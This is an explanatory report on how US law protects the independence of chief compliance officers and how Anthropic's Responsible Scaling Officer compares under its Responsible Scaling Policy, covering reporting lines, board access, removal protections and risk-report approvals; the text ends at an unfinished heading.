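# Chief compliance officer independence as a precedent for AI responsible scaling officers

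## The two offices and what independence means

A chief compliance officer (CCO) is responsible for a company's programme to prevent and detect breaches of law and internal rules. Most large American banks, drug makers and fund managers have one. Since 2023, some artificial intelligence developers have created a similar post to ensure that the company follows its own policy on catastrophic risk. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its officer the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The broader term "AI safety officer" covers anyone an AI developer designates for that job, including the RSO.

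A CCO and a responsible scaling officer both work for the company, and sometimes have to tell the people who run it that they may not do what they want. US legislators, regulators and judges have spent more than thirty years working out what lets a CCO do that and keep the job. AI developers have been working on the same problem for responsible scaling officers for about three years.

### How companies came to have compliance officers

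A CCO usually drafts internal rules, trains staff in them, runs the hotline for reports of misconduct, investigates those reports and briefs senior managers and directors on them. At a drug company, the CCO might check whether speaking fees paid to doctors are really rewards for prescribing. The general counsel has a different job, which is to advise and defend the company, though in many firms one person has held both titles.

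Some defence contractors and securities firms had compliance staff well before the 1990s, but a discount on fines made the post common. In November 1991, new Sentencing Guidelines took effect for companies and other organisations convicted of federal crimes. They were issued by the US Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing guidance for federal judges. Under the guidelines, a judge starts with a base fine that reflects the seriousness of the offence, then multiplies it by a factor that depends on a "culpability score". The score starts at five points, which puts the multiplier between 1 and 2. An effective compliance programme takes off three points, which lowers the multiplier to between 0.4 and 0.8. If nothing else affects the score, the range for a base fine of $10 million falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

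To earn those three points, a company had to, among other things, give overall responsibility for compliance to specific people among its "high-level personnel." This condition was about rank, so it ruled out a junior clerk but allowed a division head with sales targets.

Rank is a poor safeguard when the wrongdoers are senior themselves. Enron, a Houston energy trader, collapsed in December 2001 after its executives had hidden debt in partnerships off its balance sheet. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran some of those partnerships, and Enron's directors had waived the company's code of conduct so that he could. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following year. It required the audit committees of listed companies to set up a channel for confidential complaints about accounting, and told the Sentencing Commission to review its rules for organisations. The Act did not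 create the CCO post. But when the Commission revised the Guidelines in 2004, it added a provision, absent from the 1991 text, that whoever ran the programme from day to day was to have direct access to the "governing authority", meaning the board of directors or the organisation's highest equivalent body.

The post meanwhile became a legal requirement in investment management. In September 2003 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, announced a settlement with Canary Capital Partners, a hedge fund he accused of trading in mutual funds on terms closed to ordinary investors. One practice was late trading, in which a client buys fund shares after the market's 4 p.m. close at that day's price, already knowing news that will move the next day's price. Another was market timing, in which a client trades rapidly in and out of a fund to exploit stale prices, at the expense of long-term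 shareholders. Investigators then found that managers at several fund companies had let favoured clients trade in these ways, in some cases because those clients placed other money with them, which raised their fees. In December 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator, adopted rules requiring registered funds and investment advisers to appoint a CCO.

In 1991 the worry was that no senior person was in charge of compliance, but by 2004 it was that senior people might themselves be the problem and the compliance officer needed a way to bypass them.

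### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic created the post of responsible scaling officer (RSO) as part of a public commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In the first version, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) defined these risks as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, Anthropic committed in that version to appointing an RSO and kept the commitment in versions 2.0 to 2.2. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 2026, retains the post. The RSO is a designated staff member responsible for the policy's implementation, whose duties include approving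 certain development and release decisions and receiving reports of noncompliance.

Anthropic has publicly named two responsible scaling officers, both co-founders. Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer, held the post until October 2024, when the company announced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would succeed him. It is less certain who holds the post in late 2026, because Anthropic names nobody in version 3.4 of the policy and the evidence for Kaplan is the two-year-old announcement.

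An RSO also enforces a different kind of rule. Much of a CCO's work concerns law that outsiders wrote and the company can't repeal, whereas Anthropic wrote the RSP itself. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), an independent trust that elects a majority of the directors. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes were clarifications, but others altered central commitments. According to GovAI, Anthropic at first committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to follow unilaterally. An officer's objection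 that the rules forbid something carries less weight when the company can rewrite those rules, even if the board has to approve the change.

The more a policy leaves to judgment, the more it matters who is judging and what pressures that person is under. A critic on the forum LessWrong, commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, complained that safeguards no longer depended on the results of evaluations fixed in advance, but on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan", the chief executive and the RSO. This is a little unfair to the policy of the time, since Anthropic still published the capability levels that would require stronger safeguards. But the critic had a point about who decides, and it still applies. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the RSO ordinarily make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough.

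Those pressures are unusual because the known RSOs are co-founders of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned stock-market listing, provides for a special share that will be held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, though not on the directors whom the LTBT elects. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists Kaplan and McCandlish among the seven, along with Amodei. A typical CCO has little leverage beyond the job itself. A co-founder can be blunter, and the chief executive would probably think hard before forcing one out. But he would also be checking people with whom he started the company and shares a block of votes.

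### Who takes the risk and who checks it

Large companies tend to divide control among three layers. The Institute of Internal Auditors promoted this arrangement in 2013 as the "three lines of defence".

The business line takes the risks. At a bank, it includes the traders and lenders, who are supposed to manage the risks of their work but also earn their bonuses from it. The compliance and risk functions check the business line. The CCO heads compliance and asks whether the firm is obeying the rules, while the chief risk officer (CRO) oversees how much risk it is taking. Internal audit checks both the business line and these functions. Auditors might sample trades to see whether compliance actually reviewed the ones it signed off. They usually report to a committee of the board.

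At an AI developer, the business line consists of the teams that train models and bring them to market. The RSO belongs among the checkers and does some of the work of a CCO and some of a CRO, since the officer must judge both whether the company followed its policy and whether the remaining danger is tolerable. That is one reason evidence about CROs is relevant to the comparison. Anthropic's closest equivalent to internal audit is a pair of reviews it commits to in version 3.4, a regular internal one and a roughly annual one by an outside party. The outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were sound.

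Kaplan's position does not fit the scheme well. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes him as guiding the company's long-term research and overseeing the development of its foundation models, together with other senior technical leaders. If he was still RSO at that point, he was helping to build the models whose risks he had to judge. A bank would have a similar conflict of interest if its head of trading were also its head of compliance. The parallel is loose, since a research chief does not depend on trading bonuses, but both officers would be checking their own work.

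Staffing raises a similar problem. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Holden Karnofsky, a former member of OpenAI's board and the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was working on the RSP and reporting to Kaplan. Whether Kaplan supervised him as RSO or as chief science officer hardly matters, because Kaplan received the work either way.

### The four parts of independence

For such an officer, independence means protection from the executives the officer checks. It has four parts, and a company can grant one without the others.

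The reporting line determines who instructs the officer, appraises their work and sets their pay. A compliance officer who reports to the head of sales takes priorities from someone whose sales figures fall when the officer says no. Many companies have two reporting lines, one to an executive for daily business and one to the board for serious matters. How well this works depends on the line to the board, and an organisation chart does not show whether anyone uses it.

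Board access is the officer's right to speak to directors directly, including in an executive session, which is a meeting without management. This matters because a warning passed through the chief executive can reach the board late, softened or not at all. Access helps most when the directors are independent, meaning they have no job at the company and no significant financial tie to it. Boards often delegate these matters to a small committee. Anthropic's board has a committee for safety and risk. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

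Control of appointment, pay and removal is probably the hardest part of independence for outsiders to observe, because it can influence the officer without being exercised. A chief executive who sets the officer's bonus doesn't have to threaten to cut it. The officer knows who decides and may raise four problems in a year instead of nine, and the company's records would not show the other five.

Freedom from conflicting duties means that the officer's other work and interests don't conflict with the role. A general counsel who doubles as CCO may learn of a violation and then have to weigh disclosure against the company's defence in court. A research director who doubles as RSO may have to delay a model that his own group spent a year on. Officers in these positions would feel pressure even if no superior applied it, so a perfect reporting line and a guaranteed salary would not remove it.

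### Independence is not authority, and neither is competence

People often confuse independence with authority, which is the power to stop something, and with competence, which is the ability to judge whether it should be stopped. An officer can be strong in one of the three and badly lacking in another.

Suppose two AI developers each plan to release a model on Monday, and on Friday a late test suggests the model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. At the first company, the safety officer reports to the board. The directors set her pay and the chief executive cannot dismiss her, but she has no say over releases. She can call the chair on Friday night and speak frankly. The directors can stop the release if they meet over the weekend and order a delay, but if they wait until their next scheduled meeting, the model will already be out.

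At the second company, no release goes ahead without the officer's signature. He refuses, and nothing ships on Monday. But the chief executive sets his bonus and can replace him at will, so by Wednesday the company may have a new officer who is more willing to sign. Or the first officer may foresee this on Saturday, decide that the test result was probably a fluke, and sign.

The first officer depends on a board that is quick and willing to act, and the second on a chief executive who tolerates being told no. Neither arrangement helps much if the officer can't tell a real warning from the result of a badly run test.

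The RSO looks strong in authority and competence beside most CCOs, who more often advise on a business decision than share in making it. Anthropic gives its officer a part in approving releases, and Kaplan, a theoretical physicist by training, has worked on the science of these models for years. Independence is harder to compare. Which parts of a CCO's independence does an AI safety officer have, and which of those parts affect what executives do, according to the evidence?

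## What US rules require of a compliance officer

No general US law requires companies to appoint a chief compliance officer. Regulators require fund managers and stockbrokers to have one. A carmaker or a software company can go without, but if it commits a crime, a judge may impose a higher fine and a prosecutor may be less willing to settle. Some official standards for an independent officer therefore bind a firm from its first day in business, while others matter only after something has gone wrong.

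### The Sentencing Guidelines

The standard that applies most widely is in the federal Sentencing Guidelines. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), a chapter of its manual for judges, is the edition in force in October 2026. Section 8B2.1 lists what a company must do for a judge to treat its compliance programme as effective, and paragraph (b)(2) covers the people in charge.

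The board of directors must know what the programme contains and how it operates, and must exercise reasonable oversight of it. Senior executives must make sure the programme is effective, and at least one of them must take overall responsibility for it. Someone must also run it from day to day and report periodically to senior executives and, "as appropriate", to the board or one of its committees. The company must give that person adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or committee.

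A CCO can both hold overall responsibility for the compliance programme and run it. In some companies, though, the general counsel has overall responsibility and a compliance director two levels down runs the programme. The Commission expects that director to brief the board at least once a year. The director needs access to the board because she is the one who reads the hotline reports.

Section 8B2.1 requires direct access but does nothing more to make the officer independent. The Commission sets no conditions on who hires the officer, decides her salary or can dismiss her, and it doesn't rule out conflicting duties. No specific clause stops a company from giving a head of sales overall responsibility for the programme, though a judge might well object, since the programme must also be "generally effective" at preventing and detecting crime.

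Small organisations can do much less. The Commission accepts that their directors may manage compliance themselves, that existing staff may do the work, and that a manager may monitor it well enough by walking around the office. A start-up with thirty employees could meet the standard without a compliance officer.

These provisions have changed little in recent years. In November 2025 the Commission deleted a set of policy statements that let judges depart from the calculated fine range. One of them had allowed a higher fine when a company lacked a compliance programme that the law already required. Judges can still consider a missing programme when setting a fine within the range, and the Commission did not change the wording on compliance officers.

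### When senior executives are involved

A company normally loses the three-point credit for an effective programme if a senior executive took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it. The Commission defines wilful ignorance as failing to investigate when the circumstances would have led a reasonable person to do so.

A company needs an independent compliance officer most when its own executives are breaking the law, but in those cases it used to lose the sentencing credit for having one. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a thirty-year review by the Commission's staff, describes how the Commission gradually changed this. In 2004 it let organisations with fewer than 200 employees argue for the credit despite a senior person's involvement. A motion to extend the same chance to larger organisations failed by four votes to two. In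 2010 the Commission proposed the extension again, with conditions, and the proposal drew more public comment than any other amendment that year.

The resulting exception, section 8C2.5(f)(3)(C), is open to organisations of any size. It preserves the credit if all of the following are true:

1. Whoever has operational responsibility for the compliance programme has "direct reporting obligations" to the board or an appropriate committee, such as the audit committee.
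2. The programme detected the offence before anyone outside the organisation discovered it or was reasonably likely to.
3. The organisation promptly reported the offence to the appropriate authorities.
4. Nobody with operational responsibility for the programme took part in the offence, condoned it or was wilfully ignorant of it.

The Commission defines "direct reporting obligations" in a note. The officer must have "express authority to communicate personally" with the board or committee, promptly about any actual or potential crime and at least once a year about how well the programme is working.

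The definition requires "express" authority, so a chair's informal willingness to listen is not enough, and a careful company would write the authority into the officer's job description or the committee's charter. The officer must also be able to communicate "personally", which excludes passing messages through the general counsel. Because the authority extends to potential crimes, the officer can report a concern without first proving it.

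The word "reporting" is misleading, though, because the Commission's definition covers only the right to speak to the board. A company could let its general counsel give the CCO daily instructions, set her pay and dismiss her, and still satisfy this condition if she was free to go to the audit committee. Of the four parts of independence, the exception rewards board access but does not change the reporting line or control of removal.

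Suppose the head of sales at a manufacturer with 6,000 employees approves bribes to win a contract, and an accountant reports it to the company hotline. That week, the CCO takes the matter to the chair of the audit committee without asking the chief executive, and a month later the company reports it to the Justice Department. If the CCO had no part in the bribery, the company can keep its credit. But if she were allowed to reach the committee only through the general counsel, the company would lose the credit, even if the counsel had relayed her report in full.

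### What the credit is worth

The manufacturer starts with the usual five culpability points and gets five more because it has at least 5,000 employees and a senior executive took part. Its score of 10 carries a minimum multiplier of 2 and a maximum of 4. If the base fine is $20 million, perhaps because the company made that much from the contract, the range is $40 million to $80 million.

With the compliance credit, the score falls to 7 and the multipliers to 1.4 and 2.8, so the range becomes $28 million to $56 million. The company saves $12 million at the bottom of the range and $24 million at the top.

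A company that qualifies under the exception may well earn a larger credit too. This credit takes five points off if the company reports its offence promptly, before disclosure or an investigation is imminent, then cooperates fully and accepts responsibility. The two credits are added together, as this calculation for the same manufacturer shows.

| Credits | Culpability score | Multipliers | Fine range |
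|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 2.0 to 4.0 | $40m to $80m |
| Compliance programme only | 7 | 1.4 to 2.8 | $28m to $56m |
| Self-reporting only | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $20m to $40m |
| Both | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $8m to $16m |

The compliance credit saves the same number of dollars whether or not the company also gets credit for self-reporting. It cuts the fine by 30% for a company that gets no self-reporting credit, and cuts the smaller fine of a company that does by 60%. Giving the officer access to the board takes very little by comparison, perhaps a paragraph in a committee charter and a few hours of the directors' time each year.

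### How often companies get it

Federal courts almost never grant the compliance credit. Grilli and colleagues found that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021 received it. Judges applied the fine rules, which exclude environmental crimes and most food and drug offences, to 2,421 organisations, and about 0.5% of those received the credit.

More recent figures are no better. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's fiscal 2024 chart, *Culpability Factors Applied to Determine Fines Imposed on Sentenced Organizations*, shows that no organisation received the credit. In fiscal 2025, one of the 36 organisations sentenced under the fine rules received it, according to the Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*.

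The exception for direct reporting may never have helped any organisation in the period that Grilli and colleagues reviewed, because it requires prompt reporting of the offence and none of the 11 successful organisations reported its own. The Commission excuses a company from reporting if it reasonably concluded that no offence had occurred, but few companies that were later convicted can have met that test. Seven of the 11 had their scores increased because people with authority were involved in the crime or tolerated it, but they presumably kept the credit under the easier rules for small organisations or for less senior managers.

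The organisations in these figures are an unusual sample, so the figures are weak evidence that the scheme has no effect. About 70% had fewer than fifty employees, and almost 90% had no compliance programme for a judge to reward. Larger companies with a serious programme often negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors agree to drop the charges if the company meets its terms for a few years. Those companies avoid conviction, so they never appear in the sentencing data.

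Grilli and colleagues read the same figures more favourably, suggesting that lacking an effective programme may contribute to companies being prosecuted. That is plausible, but the data cannot establish it without a comparison group of companies that were not prosecuted. If most small private firms lack a compliance programme, then most convicted small private firms will lack one too, whether or not programmes prevent crime. About 398 of the organisations had a programme and very few of those got credit for it, which suggests that having one on paper does little to help a company in court.

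A judge must impose probation on a convicted organisation that has fifty or more employees and lacks an effective compliance programme at sentencing, and can order it to create one. Courts have given that order to about a fifth of the organisations sentenced since fiscal 2000. The order makes section 8B2.1 of the Guidelines, including the officer's direct access to the board, compulsory rather than just a way to earn a lower fine.

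The standard has probably had more influence outside the courtroom. Grilli and colleagues trace its use by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal energy regulator, whose penalty rules copy almost all of the culpability score. It also affected company law. In 1996 a Delaware court considering a settlement with directors of Caremark, a healthcare company, drew on the Guidelines in holding that directors have a good-faith duty to see that a company has adequate information and reporting systems. But that duty falls on the board and gives the compliance officer no security of her own.

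### What prosecutors ask

The Justice Department has the most practical influence over large companies because its prosecutors decide whether a company goes before a sentencing judge. In 1999 Eric Holder, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to consider the adequacy of a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to bring charges. The department's Criminal Division has published detailed guidance since 2017, titled *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*.

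Grilli and colleagues summarise the guidance as three broad questions for prosecutors: is the programme well designed, does the company apply it earnestly and in good faith, and does it work in practice? The answers can affect the form of a settlement, the size of the penalty and whether the company must accept an outside monitor. Prosecutors don't use a scored checklist or a pass mark, so a company with a weak reporting line might still persuade them that its CCO was effective.

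The September 2024 edition's more specific questions on autonomy and resources touch on every part of independence. Prosecutors ask where the compliance function sits, to whom it reports and why the company chose that arrangement. They ask whether compliance staff have a direct line to the board or audit committee, how often they meet directors and whether senior managers attend. The section on leadership also includes a question about whether the board has met privately with compliance staff. Other questions cover the officer's competing responsibilities, how pay and rank compare with those of other departments, turnover among compliance staff, and whether management has refused requests for more resources.

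The first edition, from 2017, was blunter about the control of pay and dismissal. Prosecutors were to ask who had decided the compensation, hiring and termination of compliance officers.

Perhaps the best question prosecutors ask is whether the company has stopped, changed or looked harder at any deals because of compliance concerns. An organisation chart can't show this, so the company has to give an example, such as dropping a distributor after the CCO found that the distributor's brother-in-law worked at the ministry awarding the contract. If there are no examples, it may be because nobody listens to the CCO, or because salespeople consult her early and never propose the worst deals. A prosecutor would have to read the emails to find out which.

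All of this happens after the department has begun investigating. The guidance gives a CCO no right to a private meeting with directors, and she can't complain to anyone if she never gets one. But she can use the guidance before any investigation to argue for a private meeting, by telling the chief executive that a prosecutor may one day ask who attended her meetings with the audit committee and that the company should have a good answer.

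#### Certification by the CCO

In 2022 the Justice Department tried a more direct way to strengthen CCOs. Kenneth Polite, a former CCO who then headed the Criminal Division, announced in March that prosecutors would consider requiring chief executives and CCOs to certify their company's compliance programme when a settlement's term ends. The certification would state that the programme was reasonably designed and implemented to detect and prevent violations. Glencore, a Swiss commodity trader, agreed to such a term when it pleaded guilty to bribery that May.

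Polite presented the certification as a source of power for the officer. A CCO who has to sign in three years can tell the finance department that she won't unless it pays for a new payment-screening system. Many compliance officers saw it instead as a personal legal risk, because they would be the ones signing and a false statement to the government is a crime. The certification gives an officer a reason to object and a signature to withhold, but the company can still find another officer who will sign.

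The certification's current status is uncertain. The Justice Department has required it only as a term of individual settlements. New leadership took over the department's Criminal Division in 2025 and revised its corporate enforcement policy that May. Prosecutors could leave the certification out of future agreements without repealing any rule, so a company settling in late 2026 may not have to provide one.

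### Investment funds and their advisers

The strictest of these protections apply to investment funds. A mutual fund is usually a separate legal entity with a board of directors but no employees. An investment adviser manages the fund's money for a fee. The trading scandals of 2003 showed that a fund needed a compliance officer who could stand up to the adviser. The SEC responded that December with Rule 38a-1 for funds and Rule 206(4)-7 for advisers.

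Rule 38a-1, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *§ 270.38a–1* (2016), requires the fund's board to approve the compliance officer's appointment and pay. The approval must include a majority of the directors who are not "interested persons", that is, who have no disqualifying ties to the fund or its adviser. On a board with six independent directors and two from the adviser, five votes would normally carry a decision, so the adviser's two directors would need only three independents to join them. Under the rule, at least four of the six independents must agree.

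Removing the officer requires the same votes, so an adviser who is tired of her questions can't simply replace her. He has to explain himself to the independent directors, who may want to know what her questions were. A more recent copy of the rule on FindLaw, a legal reference site, still contains these provisions on appointment, pay and removal.

The clause on removal covers only a CCO's responsibilities to the fund. Many fund CCOs work for the adviser, which may still control their staff, budget and chances of promotion. Other laws determine whether a dismissed CCO can sue for retaliation.

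The rule also requires the CCO to give the board a written report at least once a year, according to *Compliance and CCO Oversight*, the Independent Directors Council's guidance for fund directors. The report must cover how the fund's policies and procedures have operated and every material compliance matter since the previous report, so the officer can't omit embarrassing ones to avoid conflict.

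The CCO must also meet the independent directors in executive session at least once a year. If the officer only had a right to request a private meeting, using it would signal to the chief executive that something was wrong. Nobody can infer that from a meeting that is required every year. But a problem that arises soon after the meeting may have to wait almost a year unless the officer is willing to call the directors sooner.

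Finally, the rule prohibits anyone at the fund, its adviser or its principal underwriter (the firm that distributes its shares) from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing the CCO in her work. Congress had given outside auditors a similar protection in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the year before. The CCO clause is unusual because it binds individual executives as well as the fund. A portfolio manager who hides a side agreement from the CCO breaks the rule even if nobody threatens the CCO's job.

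#### The thinner rule for advisers

A fund's adviser has its own CCO, often the same person as the fund's CCO, but Rule 206(4)-7 gives the adviser's CCO far less protection. An adviser registered with the SEC must adopt written compliance policies, review them at least once a year and designate someone to administer them. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said this officer should be competent and senior enough to make others follow the policies. But the rule doesn't require board approval or a private meeting with directors, and it doesn't protect the officer from removal.

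The founder and sole owner of a hedge fund adviser with twelve employees could make his finance director the CCO, tie her bonus to the firm's profits, and dismiss her the same day she objects to a trade. None of this would breach Rule 206(4)-7, provided that she administers the policies and the firm carries out its reviews.

The main reason for the difference is probably that a fund has independent directors, whom the SEC could put between the CCO and the adviser. Many advisers are partnerships or owner-run companies without independent directors, so a clause giving such directors control over the CCO's job would not work for them. The SEC's more recent attempt to tighten the rule, in 2023, required advisers to document their annual reviews in writing but did not address independence. A federal appeals court struck down this requirement in June 2024, along with a package of rules for private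 funds.

Some rules give the CCO partial protection from dismissal. One covers swap data repositories, companies that keep records of derivatives trades under the supervision of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. According to the text on FindLaw, the company chooses whether the CCO reports to the board or to the senior officer. The board must approve the CCO's removal, but if the company has no board, the senior officer can remove the CCO alone. In either case, the company must promptly notify the regulator. This doesn't prevent a dismissal, but a chief executive might hesitate if he expects the regulator to ask for the reason.

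### Separating compliance from the legal department

The Department of Health and Human Services goes further than most other agencies on conflicting duties. Grilli and colleagues describe how its Office of Inspector General, which investigates fraud against federal health programmes, began drawing on the Sentencing Guidelines in 1998 to advise hospitals and other providers. The Guidelines don't address whether a general counsel may supervise compliance, but the office has warned against this since its first advice to hospitals.

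Its *General Compliance Program Guidance*, from November 2023, is more explicit. The compliance officer should report to the chief executive or the board, have independent access to the board, and neither lead nor report to the legal or finance department. She shouldn't give the organisation legal or financial advice, or be responsible for billing or coding.

The concern is that disclosure can conflict with legal defence. Suppose a hospital finds that it has overcharged Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, for three years. Its compliance officer may want to repay the money and tell the government quickly. The general counsel may prefer to investigate under legal privilege, which keeps the findings confidential, and say nothing until the hospital's potential liability is clear. Both positions are reasonable, which is a good reason for the board to hear them from different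 people. If the officer works for the counsel, the board may hear only the counsel's view.

However, a small provider may have only one person who understands the regulations, and a strong general counsel can give compliance more weight than a junior officer could alone. The guidance is voluntary for a company with a clean record, but it can become binding through the corporate integrity agreement that a provider or drug company signs when it settles a fraud case. Pfizer's 2009 agreement with the inspector general's office barred its CCO from being, or being subordinate to, the general counsel or chief financial officer.

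### The rules compared

Across these regimes, the authorities most consistently emphasize board access. They usually expect the CCO, at minimum, to be able to reach the directors without going through the executives she is checking. Few of them protect her from dismissal, and among the main regimes here only the fund rule gives independent directors a veto over it. The legal texts can't show whether access alone changes what executives do.

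In the table, a "duty" binds the company whether or not it has done anything wrong. A "condition of leniency" affects only the company's fine after a conviction, and a "prosecutor's question" may influence whether and how the Justice Department settles. Entries from the health department's guidance are labeled "advice" because the guidance is voluntary.

| Regime | Reporting line | Board access | Appointment, pay and removal | Conflicting duties |
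|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing Guidelines, §8B2.1 | Condition of leniency: periodic reports to senior executives | Condition of leniency: direct access to the board or a committee | No provision | No provision |
| Sentencing Guidelines, §8C2.5(f)(3)(C), when senior people were involved | No provision on who supervises the officer | Condition of leniency: express authority to speak personally to the board or a committee | No provision | No provision on other roles, though the officer must have had no part in the offence |
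| Justice Department guidance | Prosecutor's question: to whom does compliance report, and why? | Prosecutor's question: how often do compliance staff meet directors, and are executives present? | Prosecutor's question: how do pay and rank compare with other departments, and how high is turnover? | Prosecutor's question: does the officer have other roles? |
| Fund Rule 38a-1 | No provision on daily supervision | Duty: annual written report and separate annual meeting with independent directors | Duty: approval by the board and a majority of independent directors; ban on coercing the officer | No provision |
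| Adviser Rule 206(4)-7 | No provision | No provision | Duty to designate an officer, with no control over pay or removal | No provision |
| Health department guidance | Advice: report to the chief executive or board, not to legal or finance | Advice: independent access to the board | Advice in general terms only: enough independence and authority for the job | Advice: no legal or financial role, and no responsibility for billing or coding |

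## How AI developers' safety officers measure up on paper

On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power over business decisions than the main US rules give a chief compliance officer (CCO), but less job security than a mutual fund's CCO. The main evidence is version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and is apparently still current. OpenAI and Google DeepMind give similar work to committees instead of a single officer.

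An officer's position can be stronger in practice than in the company's documents, especially if the officer helped found the company. But any strength that comes from the officer personally ends when the officer leaves, and outsiders can't hold a company to something it never wrote down.

### The RSO's six duties

Anthropic gives the RSO six duties and leaves room for others:

1. proposing changes to the policy when they are needed;
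2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
4. overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including the allocation of sufficient resources;
5. receiving and addressing reports of possible noncompliance;
6. making judgment calls about what the policy means and how it applies.

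Most of this list also applies to CCOs. At banks and drug companies, they read contracts, take reports of misconduct and argue for bigger budgets, but they less often have the power to approve the company's main product.

The duty to oversee resources is vague. Suppose a safety team needs several thousand chips for two weeks to test a model, and a product team wants them at the same time. The RSO would have good grounds to insist that the tests come first, but it is less clear whether the RSO could reassign the chips or would have to ask the chief executive to.

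Interpreting the policy can matter as much as approving a release. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines as roughly double the expected rate with automation as a plausible cause. In July 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools sped up research enormously but other constraints kept overall progress steady or slowing. It decided that this would not count, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

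Someone has to make such judgments, and a physicist who has worked on these models for years is a sensible choice. But while a regulator or judge may eventually correct a bank's CCO who reads a rule too generously, no outsider has the final word on what the RSP means.

### How a Risk Report becomes a decision

Much of the RSO's formal power comes from approving Risk Reports, the assessments of catastrophic risk that Anthropic commits to publishing every three to six months. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Other employees check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment.

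The report and the internal feedback then go to the chief executive and the RSO. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, with their decisions and the feedback.

Passing the feedback on to the directors is a good safeguard. If a staff biologist thinks a test of the model's knowledge of pathogens was too easy, the directors can read her objection even if the chief executive and the RSO both dismissed it. At least 200 employees also receive the final report without redactions, so a misleading one would have many informed readers. But the directors see all this after the decision, which ordinarily doesn't require their consent. They can then complain about it or try to reverse it.

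Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve a decision to go ahead when it relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger to what other developers' models already pose. Suppose a new model would give an amateur real help with a dangerous virus, and Anthropic wants to release it because two rivals already sell models that are just as helpful. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer could not approve the report supporting that release by themselves.

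This requirement applies only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, and Anthropic doesn't specify who judges that. Executives could probably defend the same release by emphasising the model's safeguards and mentioning the rivals as a supporting point. The directors would then receive a notice instead of voting, although a director who suspected what had happened could still demand a vote.

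Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the LTBT has also been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the LTBT's approval when selecting the reviewers.

The RSO can also trigger outside scrutiny without the chief executive's agreement. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The RSO, the chief executive, the board and the LTBT can each make that judgment. An RSO who lost an argument over what to publish could therefore insist that outsiders read the full text. But the RSO can't use this power until Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold.

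#### Releases between reports

The right to approve Risk Reports gives the RSO only limited control over releases, because Anthropic doesn't issue a report with each new model. If the company publishes one in March and wants to release a model in May, there may be no new report for the RSO to approve or reject before the release.

Anthropic fills part of this gap with separate analyses of individual models. It commits to publishing one when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Employees could therefore be using such a model for weeks before the analysis appears. Anthropic must then explain in its next Risk Report how it decided to deploy the model and whether the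 decision still looks reasonable.

Anthropic sets out the approval steps for Risk Reports but does not specify whether these individual analyses go through them. For these analyses, the RSO would have to rely on the general duty to approve "relevant" decisions. That duty could well amount to a veto over every important release, but someone first has to decide which decisions are relevant.

### Gaps in the RSO's independence

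Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify who appoints the RSO, sets the officer's pay or can remove the officer. When Anthropic announced Jared Kaplan's appointment in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, it named his predecessor but did not say who chose him.

Without a special rule, the ordinary chain of command presumably applies, and the chief executive can replace the RSO. The policy gives the post itself a little protection. Anthropic commits to maintaining it, so abolishing it would require a policy change and therefore a board vote, but replacing the person who holds it would not. An AI chief executive may therefore be able to appoint a more agreeable RSO without anyone else's approval, whereas a fund adviser who wants to replace a CCO has to persuade a majority of the fund's independent directors.

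#### Access to directors

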